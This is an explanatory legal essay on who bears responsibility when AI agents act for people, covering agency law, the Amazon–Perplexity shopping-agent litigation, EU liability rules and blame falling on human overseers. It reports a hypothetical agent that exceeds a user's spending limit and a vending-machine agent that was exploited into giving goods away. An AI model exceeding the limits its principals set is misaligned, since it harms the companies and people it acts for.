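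Electronic-transactions law can hold people responsible for what their software does without making the software a legal person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, calls automated programs "electronic agents", but its official comments treat them as tools of whoever uses them. Two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. An electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and a party can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A signed token is good evidence of this.

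Companies have had little success in blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a discount. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether a mistake had undermined the contracts, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it's hard to apply to a language model because programmers don't choose its individual actions.

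The tool rule can be harsher on the user than agency law. If a human assistant ignores a 4,000-euro limit, the company may be able to deny that the assistant had authority, and the supplier can pursue the assistant. Nobody can sue the laptop agent, so the loss falls on someone else. In a 2024 model law, UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, offers countries a rule to address this. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. An order for 600 laptops from a company that usually buys two might qualify, but an order that is 2,000 euros too high probably wouldn't.

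### An order beyond the limit

In each case below, the officer may spend up to 5,000 euros per order and has told the agent to spend at most 4,000. The answers are likely results under ordinary agency principles, though details vary by country.

| What happened | Must the company pay? |
|---|---|
| The agent orders laptops for 4,700 euros, and the token doesn't show the 4,000-euro limit | Yes. The order is within the officer's own authority, and the supplier couldn't know about the instruction |
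| The agent orders for 6,000 euros, and the company has often paid this officer's orders of that size | Probably. The company's conduct made the officer's authority look larger than it was |
| The agent orders for 6,000 euros, and the token shows the 4,000-euro limit | Probably not. The supplier had notice of the limit |
| The agent orders for 6,000 euros, and the company finds out but hands the laptops to its designers | Yes. The company has ratified the order |

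The token matters most in the third case, where it protects the company only because the supplier could read the limit. A limit recorded only in the company's own ledger would protect the company much less. The officer did nothing obviously wrong in any of the four cases, because the instruction was clear. Whether the company can recover money from the agent's vendor depends mainly on their contract, and software vendors commonly cap their liability.

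### Amazon, Perplexity and permission from the other side

So far the supplier has been willing to deal with agents. A shop may refuse to, and the officer's permission doesn't oblige it to let the agent in. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this since Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for a real person and refusing to stop.

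Perplexity's Comet includes an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against accessing computers without authorization, and a similar Californian statute. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts while the case continued. According to FindLaw's summary, the court reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The judge followed a 2016 decision about Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) interprets that decision as letting a platform revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their credentials.

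The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy.

On 4 August the court cancelled the injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the technical facts behind the decision. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". EFF, a digital-rights group that had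 filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically correct.

The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

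Wu doubts that the technical test will last, because many agents now run on their providers' servers, and the judges left open whether a provider's control over its agent could count as access. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider would have the user's right of access unless it used the session for its own purposes, such as gathering data. This seems a better test than where a server is located, and a delegation record could help to apply it by showing what the user asked for. But Wu's test would leave Amazon unable to use hacking law against an agent it has expressly refused. Wu thinks contract law and technical blocks are enough to deal with such agents, and points out that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature shops on other retailers' sites.

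Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. On 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

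The evening before, Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use what customers put in secure storage without seeing their passwords.

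Delegation tokens could settle some of this, because an agent with its own credential would identify itself and wouldn't need the customer's password. But Amazon also wants to decide whether to deal with outside agents at all, and the customer's side can't make that decision for it by signing a token. Under the attenuation rule, customers can't pass on a right that Amazon never gave them.

A clear record of delegation could hurt the user it names, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed any user's account for using the assistant. If Amazon ever did, a token linking the customer to the agent would be useful evidence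 for it.

### The decisions behind one name

The 6,000-euro order has one person in the token's "sub" field, but several people and companies contributed to it:

- a laboratory trained the language model that misread the limit;
- a vendor turned the model into an agent and gave it an ordering tool with no running total;
- the company's IT department set the threshold above which orders need approval;
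- a manager gave the officer too many other approvals to handle that day;
- the officer wrote the request.

EU law divides duties among some of these parties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the model and the system. The model's provider has its own duties, and if the agent is high-risk, the system's provider and the deployer each have theirs. Someone who uses an agent purely for personal purposes, like Ana with her calendar, is not a deployer under the Act.

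*Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents strain this division because each party knows too little about what the others have done. The paper calls this the "many hands" problem. It opens with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal, the agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A delegation record could show who put the agent in charge of the machine, but not how much of the loss was due to the model, the set-up, or the people who exploited the agent.

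The Act's division of duties doesn't determine who pays compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It compensates natural persons for injury, property damage and loss of data, so it covers neither a company that has overspent on laptops nor a person who has been refused a loan.

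The loan applicant's better option is data protection law, which makes the organisation that controls the data liable for harm from unlawful processing. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the German legal publisher juris, that an organisation can't escape this liability just by blaming someone who worked under its authority. If the bank broke the rules, it can't defend itself just by pointing to the clerk's signature, and the applicant can bring a claim without knowing the clerk's name.

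### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that responsibility for a failure tends to fall on the human closest to it. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

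A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road, partly fits the argument. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. The driver had some control and didn't use it, so some of the blame was fair. But a record of who was in the driver's seat would have shown only one of the failures the investigators found.

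Better identity controls could increase this risk because they make it very easy to find the person who clicked "approve", while the manager who allowed 20 seconds for each request is not in the log.

Defenders of named responsibility reply that anonymity is worse. If nobody is responsible for a queue of 400 requests, nobody has much reason to shorten it. People who know their names will be on the approvals can refuse the job unless they get enough time, training and authority, and an employer that ignores them creates evidence against itself.

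British banking offers some support for this. Since 2016, banks have had to assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise managers who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer over £80,000 for failing to ensure that the bank properly supervised a supplier during a disastrous IT migration. That officer had influence over contracts and resources, whereas the loan clerk has none and could lose the job for complaining about the workload. Naming someone therefore seems likely to improve oversight when that person can change the working conditions, and much less likely otherwise.

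### What the record proves in a dispute

In court, a well-kept delegation record can show which account granted authority to which agent, and within what limits. That may be enough to disprove an officer's false claim that they never used the agent.

A record of delegation can't show what the officer understood, whether the supplier acted reasonably, or whether the company had given the officer a workable job. It also can't show that the system that produced it was reliable. In Britain, prosecutors used data from the Post Office's Horizon accounting software to help convict hundreds of people who ran local branches, over shortfalls that were often caused by software errors. Courts at the time presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained serious bugs, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change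 branch accounts without the branch's knowledge. A transaction under a branch manager's name was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed. In a dispute over an agent, the officer should likewise be able to find out who else could have changed the log, the limits or the agent's instructions.

Several decisions would clarify the law. The Perplexity case may show whether a website's terms can keep out an agent that a customer has authorised, and whether the customer or the agent's provider is liable if the agent breaks those terms. A commercial court could decide whether a supplier that receives a machine-readable spending limit must check it before relying on an order. A court may also have to decide whether an agent that ignores a clear limit is defective under the new product liability rules. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a regulator could decide the minimum time a deployer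 must give an overseer to meet its duty to provide the "necessary support".
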